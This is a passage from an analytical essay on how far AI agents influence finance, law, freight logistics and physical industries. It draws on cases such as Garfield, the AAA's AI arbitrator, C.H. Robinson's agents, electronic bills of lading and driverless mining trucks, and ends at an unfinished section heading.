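Even entirely digital payments have built-in checks that can stop an agent. In the EU and the UK, many electronic payments require the customer to prove their identity in two ways, for example with a password and a code sent to a phone, to establish that the customer agreed to the payment. Banks also run software that holds suspicious payments, and an agent's sudden payment to a new supplier at 3 a.m. may look exactly like fraud. Tools that let agents make payments have multiplied, but they don't settle who bears the loss when an agent pays the wrong person.

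Firms are also responsible for systems they don't fully understand. Outside suppliers provide 53 percent of the AI systems that British firms consider most important, according to DIGIT. In the same survey, 凤凰网 reports, only 24 percent of firms claimed a deep understanding of the third-party systems they use, and 81 percent relied mainly on suppliers' assurances about safety. Although 94 percent of firms had company-wide AI policies or standards, only around half monitored their systems continuously. A bank in that position has good reason to keep agents away from payments, even if its APIs are good.

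Regulators are still deciding which of these brakes to keep. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), published by the FCA in July 2026, sets out a spectrum of AI autonomy in retail finance and recommends changes to regulation. News coverage such as PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026) presented it as a call for tougher rules. Having people check everything is unlikely to work in the long term. According to a global survey described in *An eye on AI in financial services*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, "traditional manual oversight" is a poor fit for this technology, partly because errors become harder to detect as decisions become more automated. Knight Capital's 45 minutes of faulty trading illustrate the same problem.

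Some dangers would remain even if every firm controlled its own agents well. In November 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that agents at different institutions could react alike to similar information and so amplify market swings, as Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports. The Bank had said in April that it would test for such herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). 凤凰网 describes simulations at the Wharton School in which AI trading programs that never communicated gradually learned to react to one another in ways that amounted to manipulating prices.

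The cost model leaves out this kind of harm because a firm deciding whether to use an agent counts only its own losses. If thousands of agents sell at once, much of the damage falls on investors who never used one. Regulators therefore have a reason to restrict agents even where each firm would profit from them, especially in markets where agents can act fastest.

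## What does law show?

Legal work consists largely of reading and writing, and databases already hold most case law and many case files, so software can read much of what a lawyer reads. But an English court claim needs a person's signature, only authorised lawyers may speak for someone else in most courts, and only a judge can give judgment. Most formal legal actions still require a person, while programs could place orders in financial markets long before AI agents existed.

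This could support the hypothesis, since agents would have little influence where they can read but can't act. But it could also have little to do with digitization, because lawyers have a legal monopoly on much of their work, which might keep agents out however good the interfaces became.

### A £7,000 claim, step by step

Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* describes how Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance HR consultant, pursued a client who refused to pay her £7,000 in fees. She used Garfield, an English law firm whose only service is an AI litigation assistant for debts of up to £10,000. Garfield prepared the letter demanding payment and then the particulars of claim, the document that sets out who owes what and why.

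The Ministry of Justice's *HMCTS Reform Digital Services Evaluation* (2025) lists four ways to start a money claim in England and Wales. A claimant can post a paper form, use the older Money Claims Online website, or use the newer Online Civil Money Claims service. Organizations that sue often can use a bulk channel, which handles most money claims. Individuals don't need a lawyer for the first three, but someone must sign a statement of truth, which carries a warning about contempt of court.

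Taquidir's client defended the claim and made a counterclaim. Garfield analysed the counterclaim and drafted a response, a questionnaire about how the case should proceed, four witness statements and the bundle of documents for the trial. A barrister then argued the case at a three-hour hearing. The dispute depended on an oral agreement, so no document could settle it. The judge awarded Taquidir the full sum and dismissed the counterclaim.

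| Step | What software can read | What software can do | What people must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for payment | Invoices, contracts and emails | Draft the letter | Approve it |
| Starting the claim | The claimant's facts and the court's form | Fill in the form | Sign the statement of truth and pay the fee |
| Defence and counterclaim | The other side's documents | Analyse them and draft a response | Approve the response |
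| Preparing for trial | The case file | Draft statements and assemble the bundle | Confirm their own evidence |
| Hearing | The bundle, but not what witnesses will say | Very little | Argue the case and question witnesses |
| Judgment | Earlier judgments | Very little | Decide (the judge) |

*Compiled from Legal Futures, Ministry of Justice and JustClaim (2026).*

At the second step, two different barriers can look like one. JustClaim, a company that files small claims, opened an API to AI agents in May 2026. An agent can collect the facts and prepare a claim for up to £100,000, but the claimant has to read it, sign it and pay. An agent that tries to skip this gets an error message. JustClaim then prints the form and posts it to the court. A fully digital court would remove the need for printing, which is a problem of machine access, but it might still require the claimant's signature, which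 is a limit on the agent's delegated authority.

Digital access can also end partway through a case. When researchers evaluated Online Civil Money Claims in 2024, its cases moved to paper if they reached a hearing. For damages claims, such as those for personal injury, the interface enforces the lawyers' monopoly. The Ministry of Justice's *HMCTS Reform Digital Services Evaluation* volume on the damages service reports that registered legal professionals can issue a claim online but members of the public can't.

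### More drafting, more lawsuits, no more wins

The Census figure for professional services covers accountants and engineers as well as lawyers, and it doesn't show what they use AI for. Court documents are more informative. For *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) ran an AI-text detector on a random sample of 1,600 US federal civil complaints. The share containing AI-generated text rose from 1 percent in 2023 to 18 percent in early 2026. The detector flagged only one of the 800 complaints from before the spread of generative AI, so false alarms can't explain much of the increase.

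Many of the new users have no lawyer. Americans have had a statutory right to represent themselves in federal court since 1789. For two decades, people without lawyers brought about 11 percent of federal civil cases, excluding those filed by prisoners, but by the 2025 fiscal year their share was 16.8 percent. The growth came in cases that depend on a clear factual story, such as civil rights and consumer credit, and there was almost none in patent and securities cases. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) cites a law firm's count in which employment suits by people without lawyers rose 49 percent in a year.

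Complaints drafted with AI don't seem to win more often. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) compared complaints that showed strong signs of AI drafting with others from the same period, all filed by people without lawyers. The AI-flagged complaints cited far more legal sources, but courts dismissed 61.1 percent of them, compared with 53.6 percent of the rest. This doesn't prove that AI makes a case worse, because easier drafting may attract people with weaker cases who would once have given up.

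AI has helped people start cases without giving them much more influence over how the cases end. But it has had a large effect on the courts' workload. Shah and Levy found that by mid-2025, cases brought without a lawyer were generating 158 percent more docket entries per court in their first six months than before generative AI. Each entry is a motion, response or order that someone at the court must handle.

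Research remains a weak point even for professional tools. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and others in which leading legal research systems hallucinated 17 to 33 percent of the time, even though they retrieve real documents before answering. With error rates that high, lawyers have to check the answers, which reduces the saving.

### What happened when Chile opened its courts to electronic filing

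The best evidence on the effects of letting people take legal action online comes from Chile and involves no AI. Before 2016, Chilean courts published case files online, but plaintiffs had to file in person. A new law made electronic filing compulsory in thirteen of the country's seventeen jurisdictions in July 2016 and in the four largest that December. The law did not change creditors' rights or the legal standards for civil claims.

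Chen, Ramos-Maqueda and Silveira (2026), in *Digital State Capacity and Contract Enforcement*, followed more than five million civil cases and found that monthly filings rose by 28 percent. Most of the growth came from small, standardized debt claims that creditors filed only to document that the debt was uncollectable. After filing, they declared that they would not pursue the claim further. The number of other cases barely changed in the first year. Firms that had already filed many cases increased their filings the most, though less profitable firms also became more likely to file.

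This fits the scarcest-layer argument, because a trip to the courthouse costs little relative to a dispute over a factory but can cost more than a $50 debt. The estimate has some weaknesses. The two groups of courts changed only five months apart, which leaves little time to compare them, and the 28 percent is a simple increase over about three years. Comparing courts before and after adoption gave a similar average of 22.3 percent, but incoming cases began to decline relative to the earlier trend after about six months.

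Making filing easier doesn't always lead to more filing. Yang studied 70 US bankruptcy courts that introduced electronic systems at different times and found that bankruptcies fell, even though debtors could now file from home. The same systems let debtors look up other people's cases, and Yang's results suggest that this information was a key reason for the fall. A debtor, who files for bankruptcy perhaps once in a lifetime, may reconsider after reading what happened to others, whereas a lender with 10,000 unpaid accounts has a strong reason to use an easier way to file.

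### Debt suits by the thousand

Debt collection has grown in the US, as it has in Chile. Pew Charitable Trusts' *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (2020) reports that debt suits rose from under 1.7 million in 1993 (one in nine civil cases) to about 4 million in 2013 (one in four). Pew links this to rising household debt and the growth of debt buyers, firms that buy unpaid debts for as little as a cent on the dollar, but doesn't attribute it to electronic filing.

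The case for automation as a cause is stronger for the recent surge in filings. The National Center for State Courts' *Early data signals increased civil filings, decreased clearance rates in 2025* shows contract cases in the reporting states rising from about 762,000 in 2021 to more than 1.3 million in 2025, while injury and property cases grew only modestly. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026), one debt buyer, LVNV Funding, filed nearly five times as many suits in 2025 as in 2019 in the four states with data, and accounted for 23 percent of all debt suits in those states. GBH's *Consumer debt collection cases spike 60% in two years in Mass. courts* (2026) reports that three debt buyers file more than half of consumer debt cases in Massachusetts.

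The consulting firm January Advisors has suggested that automated systems and cheaper electronic filing made suing in bulk profitable, according to Hoodline's *Debt Collector Swamps St. Louis Courts With Pocket Change Lawsuits* (2026). In The New York Times' *It’s Easier Than Ever for Debt Collectors to Take Consumers to Court* (2026), Stanford law professor David Freeman Engstrom says technology lets debt buyers analyse large batches of overdue accounts, so they can make money from smaller balances. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Surge to Pre-Pandemic Highs* (2025) notes that researchers at the National Center for State Courts have raised the possibility that AI makes it easier for collectors to produce complaints.

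These are plausible opinions, not measurements. Household debt is at a record, and courts received unusually few debt suits during the pandemic, so some increase after 2021 would have happened anyway. Still, the growth is clearly compatible with the lawyers' monopoly. Nearly all debt collectors have a lawyer, and a law licence limits who can file suits but not how many they file, so one lawyer with good software can sue thousands of people.

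### Garfield and the AI arbitrator

Garfield serves people and small businesses that are owed money and can't afford a lawyer. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised it in 2025 as the country's first purely AI-based law firm. The SRA says that Garfield takes a step only when the client has approved it, and that named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces. The system also can't propose case law, which removes the task where language models are most likely to invent things. According to AAA-ICDR's *Garfield Law*, Garfield's founders combined a language model with an expert system, which is software that follows fixed rules, to constrain the model's output.

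In just over a year, users started more than 600 claims on the platform, and Garfield recovered or resolved more than £500,000 for them, by the company's count. That is about £830 per claim started, though some were presumably still in progress. These numbers are small. Online Civil Money Claims, which isn't the main channel, took more than 330,000 cases in its first five years or so, over 60,000 a year.

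Garfield's founder, Philip Young, says Taquidir's case would not have existed without Garfield, because she couldn't afford lawyers. If that is typical, the AI is adding legal actions that nobody would otherwise have brought, and counting the lawyers it replaces would miss most of its effect. The client still chooses to sue, but a client without legal training can't easily judge whether the particulars of claim are any good.

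The American Arbitration Association has gone further and let AI draft the decision itself. Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties agree to accept a third person's ruling, called an award. In November 2025 the association launched an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that need no hearing (AAA-ICDR, 2025). The AI analyses the claims and evidence, applies the law and drafts an award. A trained human arbitrator then reviews the draft, revises it if needed and issues it, according to the AAA-ICDR (2025) information sheet. Mayer Brown (2025) reports that the association trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards and that both parties must opt in.

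Alvarez & Marsal (2026), a consultancy, projects savings of 20 to 35 percent in time and 30 to 50 percent in cost. These forecasts do not measure how often the human arbitrator changes the result, which matters most here. Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator* describes the system as a supervised workflow, "not a robot judge". That is accurate for the formal arrangement, but whether it is accurate in practice depends on whether tired supervisors still check a well-written draft carefully.

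AI drafts awards in construction disputes, even though construction trails most other sectors in using AI. When the parties have agreed to settle a dispute on documents alone, a machine can read everything in the case, whatever the building site is like. How much of the particular task a machine can access matters more here than the average for the sector.

### When nobody reads the draft

A document can settle a case without anyone in authority considering it. In most US debt suits with available data, the defendant never responds, and the court enters a default judgment for the collector without weighing the facts. Pew Charitable Trusts put the share at more than 70 percent over the previous decade, while Hoodline gives about 40 percent for St. Louis County. Pew's upper estimate for 2022 is 4.7 million debt suits. If those rates applied nationally, that many suits would have led to between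 1.9 and 3.3 million default judgments.

The collector can then take part of the debtor's wages. A Michigan woman lost a quarter of her wages for more than eight weeks over an old utility bill she didn't know she owed. Some states require courts to check the collector's evidence first, but research in California, Connecticut and Minnesota suggests that courts may not do this thoroughly. If software selected the debt and wrote the complaint, and neither the defendant nor the court examined it, then the software came close to deciding the case, even though the collector's lawyer and the judge kept their formal authority.

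Today that software is probably mostly conventional, so these cases add little to the influence of AI agents. But they show how an agent could gain influence in court without any change in the rules, if a collector let it choose whom to sue.

AI can also help courts examine claims more closely. Los Angeles Superior Court is working with Stanford researchers on AI-supported review of debt claims. In preliminary evaluations, human reviewers with AI assistance made 53 percent fewer errors and took 33 percent less time than those without it, according to Pew Charitable Trusts. If the result holds up, AI assistance could restore some of the scrutiny that courts lost because of the volume of suits.

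### Fabricated citations

Lawyers also sign documents they haven't read. Damien Charlotin, a law lecturer in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-hallucinated material, usually citations to cases that don't exist. It listed 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90 percent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill AI, a legal software company. The database grew by about five decisions a day between those dates.

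People without lawyers made many of these filings, but far from all. Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* counts 14 US decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. The trend is the same in Canada, where Law360 Canada found 7 decisions flagging fictitious cases in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026. These counts don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble. Judges may also have become better at spotting fakes.

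The penalties have grown. One court ordered a lawyer to pay opposing counsel more than $55,000 and recommended that the Alabama State Bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise (UIC Law Library, *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*). A federal court in Oregon ordered another lawyer to pay more than $100,000 (heise online, *AI hallucinations in court*). In England, the large firm Pinsent Masons misled the High Court by relying on AI search results and referred itself to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (Slaughter and May, *First court case win for AI powered law firm*). An English immigration tribunal has warned lawyers that they are likely to be referred too if they fail to supervise AI properly.

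Court rules are moving in the same direction. UNC Law Library describes a 2026 rule change in one southern US state that requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". Such a rule permits AI drafting but holds a person responsible for the result. In the cost model, sanctions raise the loss from an error, and verification rules raise the cost of checking. Neither makes the court's records or filing system less accessible to software.

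Since case law is online, a program can catch an invented case fairly easily. It is harder to catch a real case that doesn't support the argument, and a lawyer who relies on the program to catch invented cases may not check for that problem.

### Digitization or monopoly?

It is fairer to count a lever as open if software could operate it, and to treat rules about who may operate it as a separate cause. Counting every lever reserved for certain people as closed would make law fit the hypothesis automatically. By this standard, the English damages service is largely open to software but reserved for lawyers, while a claim that JustClaim has to send by post is closed.

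Chile's experience supports the access explanation. Creditors' rights stayed the same, but routine filings jumped once the reform opened access to the courts. The US debt suits also support this explanation, but less certainly. In both countries, the extra volume came from firms using conventional tools, as it did in share trading.

The monopoly explains some things that access can't. Garfield needed a regulator's approval and named solicitors before it could offer its services, and better court software wouldn't have changed that. But Taquidir and every plaintiff in Cohen-Sasson's data could have brought their claims without a lawyer. Agents still don't act alone in small claims, which suggests that licensing isn't the main obstacle. As with Garfield's named solicitors, someone still has to answer for the outcome. JustClaim requires the claimant's signature, and the American Arbitration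 Association keeps a human arbitrator even when both parties have chosen AI.

The surge in suits by people without lawyers fits neither explanation well. People have had the right to sue without a lawyer for more than two centuries, so the surge didn't come from a change in the lawyers' monopoly. It began around the time language models became good at drafting, and that new capability probably made it possible. Plaintiffs could file what an agent drafted, but this didn't help them win.

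Access therefore seems to predict the volume of routine legal actions better than it predicts who decides contested ones. If agents gain substantial influence in law soon, it will most likely be in undefended debt claims. The records are standardized, many courts accept electronic filings, one lawyer can take responsibility for thousands of cases, and the defendant usually doesn't turn up.

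## What do logistics and physical industries show?

When a container goes from a factory in Vietnam to a shop in Ohio, people and software handle the pricing, booking and paperwork, while cranes, ships and trucks move it. AI agents already do a good deal of the pricing, booking and paperwork at some freight companies. Machines increasingly do the physical work without a driver or operator, but they mostly run on control software and specialised AI that came before language-model agents.

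### One container, step by step

Suppose an American retailer imports a container of garden furniture. Its freight forwarder, a company that arranges transport for others, books space on a ship. The exporter declares the container's weight, and the shipping line issues a bill of lading. When the ship arrives, the line releases the container, a broker finds a truck, and someone books a delivery time at the warehouse.

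| Step | Usual form |
|---|---|
| Booking space on the ship | Structured message, or email from smaller customers |
| Declaring the weight | Structured message |
| Bill of lading | Mostly paper |
| Tracking the container | Structured message |
| Customs declaration | Structured message, compiled from invoices and packing lists in many formats |
| Arrival notice | Structured message or email |
| Release from the port | Local websites, emails and paper |
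| Finding a truck | Mostly phone and email |
| Booking a delivery time | Phone, email or the warehouse's website |
| Proof of delivery | Signed paper or a scan |

*Own classification of typical practice. Ports and companies differ.*

Most of the structured messages in this table report information. After its first five years, the Digital Container Shipping Association (DCSA), a standards body set up by large container lines, counted more than 120 million tracking requests a month using its standard. These requests only read data. Releasing a container changes who can take it away, and DCSA's 2026 roadmap lists container release among the processes "for which no API standards exist today". An agent can therefore track the furniture much more easily than it can get it released from the port.

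### Why the bill of lading is still on paper

A bill of lading is a receipt for the goods and a record of the agreed terms. It is also a document of title, so whoever holds the original can claim the cargo. A scan can't serve this purpose because two people could hold identical copies. An electronic bill needs a system that lets only one party control it at a time, which is a stricter requirement than being machine-readable.

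On a shipment from Australia to China, a paper bill of lading can spend weeks passing through banks in London and Singapore, according to the Company of Master Mariners of Australia's *Shipping industry pushes toward electronic bills of lading*. If the cargo arrives before the bill, the buyer may have to pay for the delay. The buyer can instead offer the shipping line a letter of indemnity, a promise to cover the line's losses if someone else turns up with the original bill.

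In November 2025, 12.8 percent of bills of lading were electronic, according to slides from DCSA (2025). The share was 1.2 percent in 2021, according to FreshPlaza's *DCSA's member carriers commit to a fully standardised electronic bill of lading*, which also reports that shipping lines issue about 45 million bills a year. At that volume, around 39 million are still on paper. DCSA's nine member lines have promised to reach 100 percent by 2030, so the share would have to rise by more than 17 percentage points a year. It rose by about 9 points between 2024 and late 2025. Chen and Li (2026), in *Accelerating Electronic Bill of Lading Adoption*, call adoption "stubbornly low" despite such pledges.

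The International Chamber of Commerce's *Survey shows steady rise of global adoption of electronic Bills of Lading* (2024) reports that 49.2 percent of firms used electronic bills at least some of the time. In the same year, only about 4 percent of bills were electronic.

Both numbers can be right because everyone who handles a bill has to accept the format. Suppose five firms handle each bill, and each accepts electronic bills with probability q, independently of the others. The share of bills that can be electronic is then

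s = q⁵

If q is 0.492, s is only 2.9 percent, but s rises to 33 percent when q is 0.8 and to 77 percent when q is 0.95. The independence assumption is crude, since firms that like electronic bills probably trade with one another, and a firm that uses some electronic bills may refuse others. But the formula shows how half of all firms can use electronic bills while nearly all bills stay on paper. It also suggests that growth could be slow for years and then fast.

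ICC agrees that secure platforms exist and that a main historical barrier has been the need for many parties to move together. The iron ore trade supports this, since a few large sellers can coordinate and their banks have good reason to cooperate. Four mining companies account for about three quarters of the world's iron ore trade, and they aimed to use electronic bills for a quarter of their shipments by 2025. They passed that target by mid-2024, according to ICC Academy's *How the electronic bill of lading (eBL) is transforming digital trade*.

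The law is another obstacle, because few countries give electronic trade documents the same effect as paper. Britain has done so since 2023. In countries without such a law, the parties can agree by contract to treat the two as equivalent, as DCSA's *The electronic bill of lading and the architecture of trust* explains.

### Why TradeLens closed

In 2018, IBM and a division of Maersk, one of the largest container lines, launched TradeLens, an attempt to put everyone in container shipping on a shared record. Exporters, shipping lines, ports and customs offices would post each event and document to one system instead of emailing copies. It used a blockchain, a database that several parties hold copies of so that none can secretly change it. Users therefore wouldn't have to trust Maersk to keep honest records.

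IBM and Maersk announced the closure of TradeLens in November 2022. FreightWaves' *TradeLens global data-sharing platform shuttering* reports that Maersk said it had built a viable platform but had not achieved "full global industry collaboration". The Maritime Executive's *Maersk and IBM Abandon Blockchain TradeLens Platform* cites analysts who said the industry was sceptical of a product partly owned by a competitor. A shipping line's bookings reveal its customers, routes and volumes. Even if a blockchain protects those records from tampering, a rival could still earn fees on them or help set the platform's rules.

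Yet many rivals joined TradeLens, and by mid-2019 five of the six largest ocean carriers were using it, according to ABI Research. Signing up probably took little work, but making TradeLens their main record would have meant rebuilding their own systems around Maersk's product. Ports, banks and thousands of small forwarders also had to take part. Maersk said it closed TradeLens because the platform was not commercially viable, so it might have failed for lack of paying customers even if every shipping line had been enthusiastic.

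DCSA's approach requires less of rivals because each company keeps its own system and they agree only on the format of the messages between them. By November 2025, four member lines and six providers of electronic bills had implemented DCSA's standard for bills of lading.

TradeLens shows a gap in the cost model, which assumes one firm can decide to pay the connection cost. The furniture retailer could spend heavily on its own systems and still receive a paper bill because one bank insists on paper.

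### Agents at freight brokers

A freight broker finds trucks for companies with goods to move and earns the difference between what the customer pays and what the trucking company accepts. Brokers have given AI agents more freedom to act than most banks or law firms have, although a forecast based on machine access would rank freight brokerage low. Shippers, brokers and truckers still make nearly 80 percent of US truckload bookings mainly by phone and email, according to FreightWaves' *Fleetworks’ $17 million funding fuels AI dispatcher innovation*.

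C.H. Robinson, one of the largest freight brokers, managed about 37 million shipments and $23 billion in freight in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. The report includes the company's filing to US securities regulators, which describes more than 30 AI agents that quote prices, process orders and set appointments.

According to slides from C.H. Robinson (2026), an agent reads a customer's emailed request for a quote, gets a price from the company's pricing engine and emails an answer, all in about 32 seconds. Employees set the pricing strategy beforehand and give feedback afterwards, but nobody approves individual quotes. The company's chief executive said in June 2026 that an agent now answers every request, whereas employees had answered about 60 percent and could take 20 minutes (Fortune's *AI is handling 100% of C.H. Robinson's customer quotes* (2026)). Many of the agent's quotes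 therefore answer requests that employees would have left unanswered.

A pricing engine built on conventional data science chooses the price, and the agent connects that engine to a customer who prefers email. By the definition of influence used here, much of the decision belongs to the older software and the people who set its strategy, so the agent has less influence than it may seem to.

The volume of work the agents do is also hard to measure. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Eden Prairie's C.H. Robinson, a logistics stalwart, disrupting industry with AI* (2025) reports that C.H. Robinson's agents performed more than 3 million shipping tasks and cut the time to process an emailed order from four hours to 90 seconds. The article doesn't say over what period they performed the 3 million tasks. Even if all of them were in 2025, that would be about one task for every twelve shipments, and each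 shipment involves several tasks. By March 2026 the company had gone from dozens of agents to hundreds and had automated appointments at 42,000 locations, according to a statement from C.H. Robinson (2026). The STAT Trade Times' *C.H. Robinson launches AI agents to reduce global freight delays* (2026) reports that the agents it introduced for global freight in October cut quoting times from days to minutes.

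The March statement includes an analysis of truckload shipments over two years. Shipments whose orders and appointments went through AI reached the market 11 percent faster on average, and on-time pickups were 7 percent better. These are correlations in the company's own data. If agents get the simple shipments and employees get the difficult ones, the agents' results will look good even if the agents make no difference. The evidence that the work has changed is firmer. The Star Tribune reports that employees now process 40 percent more shipments per person per day and that total employment has fallen.

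Fura Freight, a much smaller US broker, has gone further. Its agent, Donna, handles more than 40 percent of its bookings, and the company expects this to reach 90 percent by the end of 2027, according to *美國 Fura Freight：AI 明年將包辦九成貨運預訂* (葉, 2026). Donna checks that a trucking company meets the rules, negotiates a rate by phone and completes the booking, which a team leader then confirms. Negotiating a rate commits money, so it is closer to a consequential decision than passing on a price is. How much authority the team leader keeps depends on how often he or she rejects a deal, which Fura hasn't published. Fura's strategy, described in FreightWaves' *AI Freight Roll-Up*, is to buy small brokerages and automate them, so the company has an incentive to present its agent favorably.

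Other brokers buy agents from suppliers. Augment, a San Francisco startup, sells an agent called Augie that quotes, books and tracks loads using phone calls, emails, websites and business software. *Augment raises $100 million to expand AI agents across freight and distribution* (Hatzis, 2026) reports that the company expects to save its customers more than 1.5 million hours of work this year, equivalent to about 750 full-time employees across some of the largest freight companies in America. Augment's logistics customers together manage $100 billion in freight, including any that Augie doesn't handle. The chief executive declined to disclose how many customers are actively using Augie.

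Augment's customers also include large distributors, but in PYMNTS's May survey, none of 20 wholesalers would let an agent do more than look things up. Perhaps executives don't count sending a quote as an action. Suppliers may also exaggerate. Hill (2026) argues in *The AI your tech company is selling you isn't AI* that many products sold as AI dispatchers are rules engines, conventional software that follows fixed instructions.

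### Why freight and not finance?

The systems inside a large freight broker are highly accessible to software, so freight broking is less of a counterexample to the hypothesis than it appears. C.H. Robinson's agents work with Navisphere, its system for managing shipments, which already connected customers, trucking companies and 44 outside software systems. Navisphere held the records, and software could use it to quote and book. Communication with people outside the company was the inaccessible part, but language models are very good at reading emails.

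Those emails had also kept conventional software from automating the work. Startups such as Uber Freight tried to match loads to trucks digitally and found it more complicated than matching passengers to drivers, according to the Star Tribune. In its filing, C.H. Robinson says its agents do work that had "defied automation for decades". In share trading, by contrast, fast, low-cost algorithms already handled most of the actions that could be automated before agents arrived.

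This fits the possibility that agents gain most in moderately accessible sectors. The cost model also suggests that agents would gain influence in freight, because brokers handle enormous numbers of similar loads and a bad quote on one might cost only a few hundred dollars. Since volume, error costs and access all favour agents here, freight can't show which of them matters most.

Agents also create records as they work. When a shipment lacks a pickup confirmation, C.H. Robinson's agent can phone the trucking company to ask whether the driver collected the load. The company told the Journal of Commerce (2025) that such data was "previously invisible to our systems" and now feeds another agent that updates predicted arrival times. Some forwarders also let customers' agents connect to their systems. Freight Right's *Book, Quote & Track Freight with AI* advertises an MCP server through which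 a customer's agent can book and manage shipments.

### Sensors, controllers and actuators

To lift a container or otherwise act on the physical world, software needs sensors to take measurements and actuators, such as motors or valves, to move things. The sensors supply the record, the actuators are the lever, and the program in the controller that connects them serves as the workflow.

In a water tank, for example, a sensor measures the level at 1.8 metres, and a controller compares this with a target of 2.0 metres and opens a valve. It repeats the comparison many times a second and closes the valve when the water reaches the target. Factories have used programmable controllers for such jobs since about 1970. Few people would call the tank's controller an AI agent, and a language model would be a poor replacement for the same reasons as in high-speed trading.

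A general-purpose agent is more likely to set the controller's targets than to operate equipment directly. It could read the weather forecast and the price of electricity, decide to fill the tank overnight, and change the target to 2.5 metres. The old controller would still operate the valve. This could give the agent considerable influence over the waterworks, but only if the controller accepts new targets from other software.

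The specialized AI in a driverless truck recognizes other vehicles and plans a path around them, so it arguably meets the broad definition of an AI agent, but it can only drive. If driverless trucks counted as evidence about general-purpose agents, mining would look like one of those agents' greatest successes, even though mining companies were running such trucks more than a decade before ChatGPT.

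AI that moves machines is still rare in ordinary businesses. In Eurostat's 2025 survey, about 1 percent of EU firms used it, compared with roughly 12 percent that used AI to analyse text. The survey question covers autonomous robots, vehicles and drones but leaves out conventional robots, such as those that weld car bodies, so the 1 percent figure greatly understates how much physical work machines do.

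### Why driverless trucks started in mines

Mining companies began using driverless haul trucks commercially in 2008, first at a copper mine in Chile and soon after in iron ore mines in Western Australia. The consultancy GlobalData counted roughly 2,000 haul trucks worldwide that were driverless or equipped to be by mid-2024.

A haul truck carries rock from a digger to a crusher or dump and returns for more. The mine keeps a detailed digital map of its roads, and the trucks find their position by satellite. Central software assigns each truck a destination and sets the order in which trucks cross junctions. Every other vehicle in the area, including a supervisor's pickup, carries a device that reports its position. Radar and laser sensors stop the truck if they detect an unexpected obstacle.

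The truck therefore needs much less skill than a taxi driver. It doesn't have to predict whether a cyclist will turn, because the site has no cyclists and every other vehicle transmits its position. The company has made the surroundings machine-readable instead of building a machine that can handle any surroundings. In this sense, control over a site is a physical form of machine access. It lowers the error rate, and keeping people out also makes each error less harmful. Some dangers remain. In 2019, two driverless trucks collided at an Australian mine after heavy rain.

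Warehouses work in a similar way. Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot. Many of these are low, wheeled machines that slide under a shelf and carry it to a worker. They drive in a fenced area with markers on the floor, and employees who enter it wear a vest that makes nearby robots slow down. Workers at the edge still pick many of the items by hand, because a bin may contain a teddy bear, a phone case and a bag of screws, and fencing off the area doesn't make such different objects easier for a robot to grasp.

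Public roads are harder to control, and driverless freight trucks arrived there much later. Aurora began running them between Dallas and Houston in 2025. It had covered about 250,000 driverless miles by January 2026 and planned to have more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of that year. A long-distance truck may cover 100,000 miles a year, so Aurora's total was about what two or three such trucks would drive in a year, in a country with around two million heavy truck drivers.

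Even Aurora chose the most controlled part of the road network. Its trucks follow mapped routes, mainly on motorways, which have no pedestrians and few junctions. Kodiak, another American developer, first put driverless trucks to work carrying sand on private roads in the Texas oilfields. Driverless trucks seem to be spreading from closed sites as the software improves, as we would expect if site control and software skill can substitute for each other.

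### Factories, farms and building sites

| Industry | What machines already do with little human control | What makes the surroundings predictable | What people still mostly do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | Weld, paint and move parts | Fixed robot cells and identical parts | Varied assembly, repairs and changeovers |
| Crop farming | Steer tractors along planned rows | Mapped private fields and satellite positioning | Pick soft fruit and clear blockages |
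| Dairy farming | Milk cows | A stall that holds each cow in place | Treat sick animals |
| Construction | Mark out floors and drive piles on some sites | Little, except on large repetitive projects | Most building work |

*Own summary of common practice.*

A factory can be highly automated and still closed to AI agents, since each machine may have its own controller that was never meant to take instructions from outside. General Motors installed an industrial robot in 1961, and factories worldwide had more than 4.6 million robots by 2024. A welding robot can work with almost no sensing because the conveyor puts each car body in the same place. General-purpose agents are much less common on the factory floor. According to RTInsights' *The Economic Impact of AI Agents in Industrial Operations* (2025), the obstacles include scattered data, inconsistent formats and old control systems, and a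 successful pilot is hard to repeat at other factories because their equipment and workflows differ.

We can therefore infer almost nothing from manufacturing's below-average AI adoption about how much of its physical work is automated. Farming challenges the surveys more strongly. Agriculture ranks near the bottom in both digital records and AI use, but the US Department of Agriculture found that 70 percent of large crop farms used automatic steering in 2023. In 2022, John Deere introduced a tractor that can work a field with nobody in the cab while the farmer watches by phone. Dutch farmers have had milking robots since 1992, which identify each cow from a tag and attach the milking cups with a robot arm.

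These farms all have controlled sites, which a survey of digital records would miss. A farmer may keep accounts on paper, but the field has known boundaries, nobody else drives in it, and a vehicle with a satellite receiver can follow a row to within a few centimetres. Automation of fruit picking lags on the same farms because each strawberry is in a slightly different place and bruises easily, so picking still takes skill even when the site is controlled.

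Construction has some automation too. Robots can print a building's floor plan onto bare concrete to show workers where the walls go. Autonomous machines also drive steel piles for solar farms, where thousands of identical piles go into open ground at planned positions. By contrast, on an ordinary building site, the ground, walls and access routes change from week to week, and several subcontractors work around one another with their own equipment.

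### Does mining lead because of data, site control or money?

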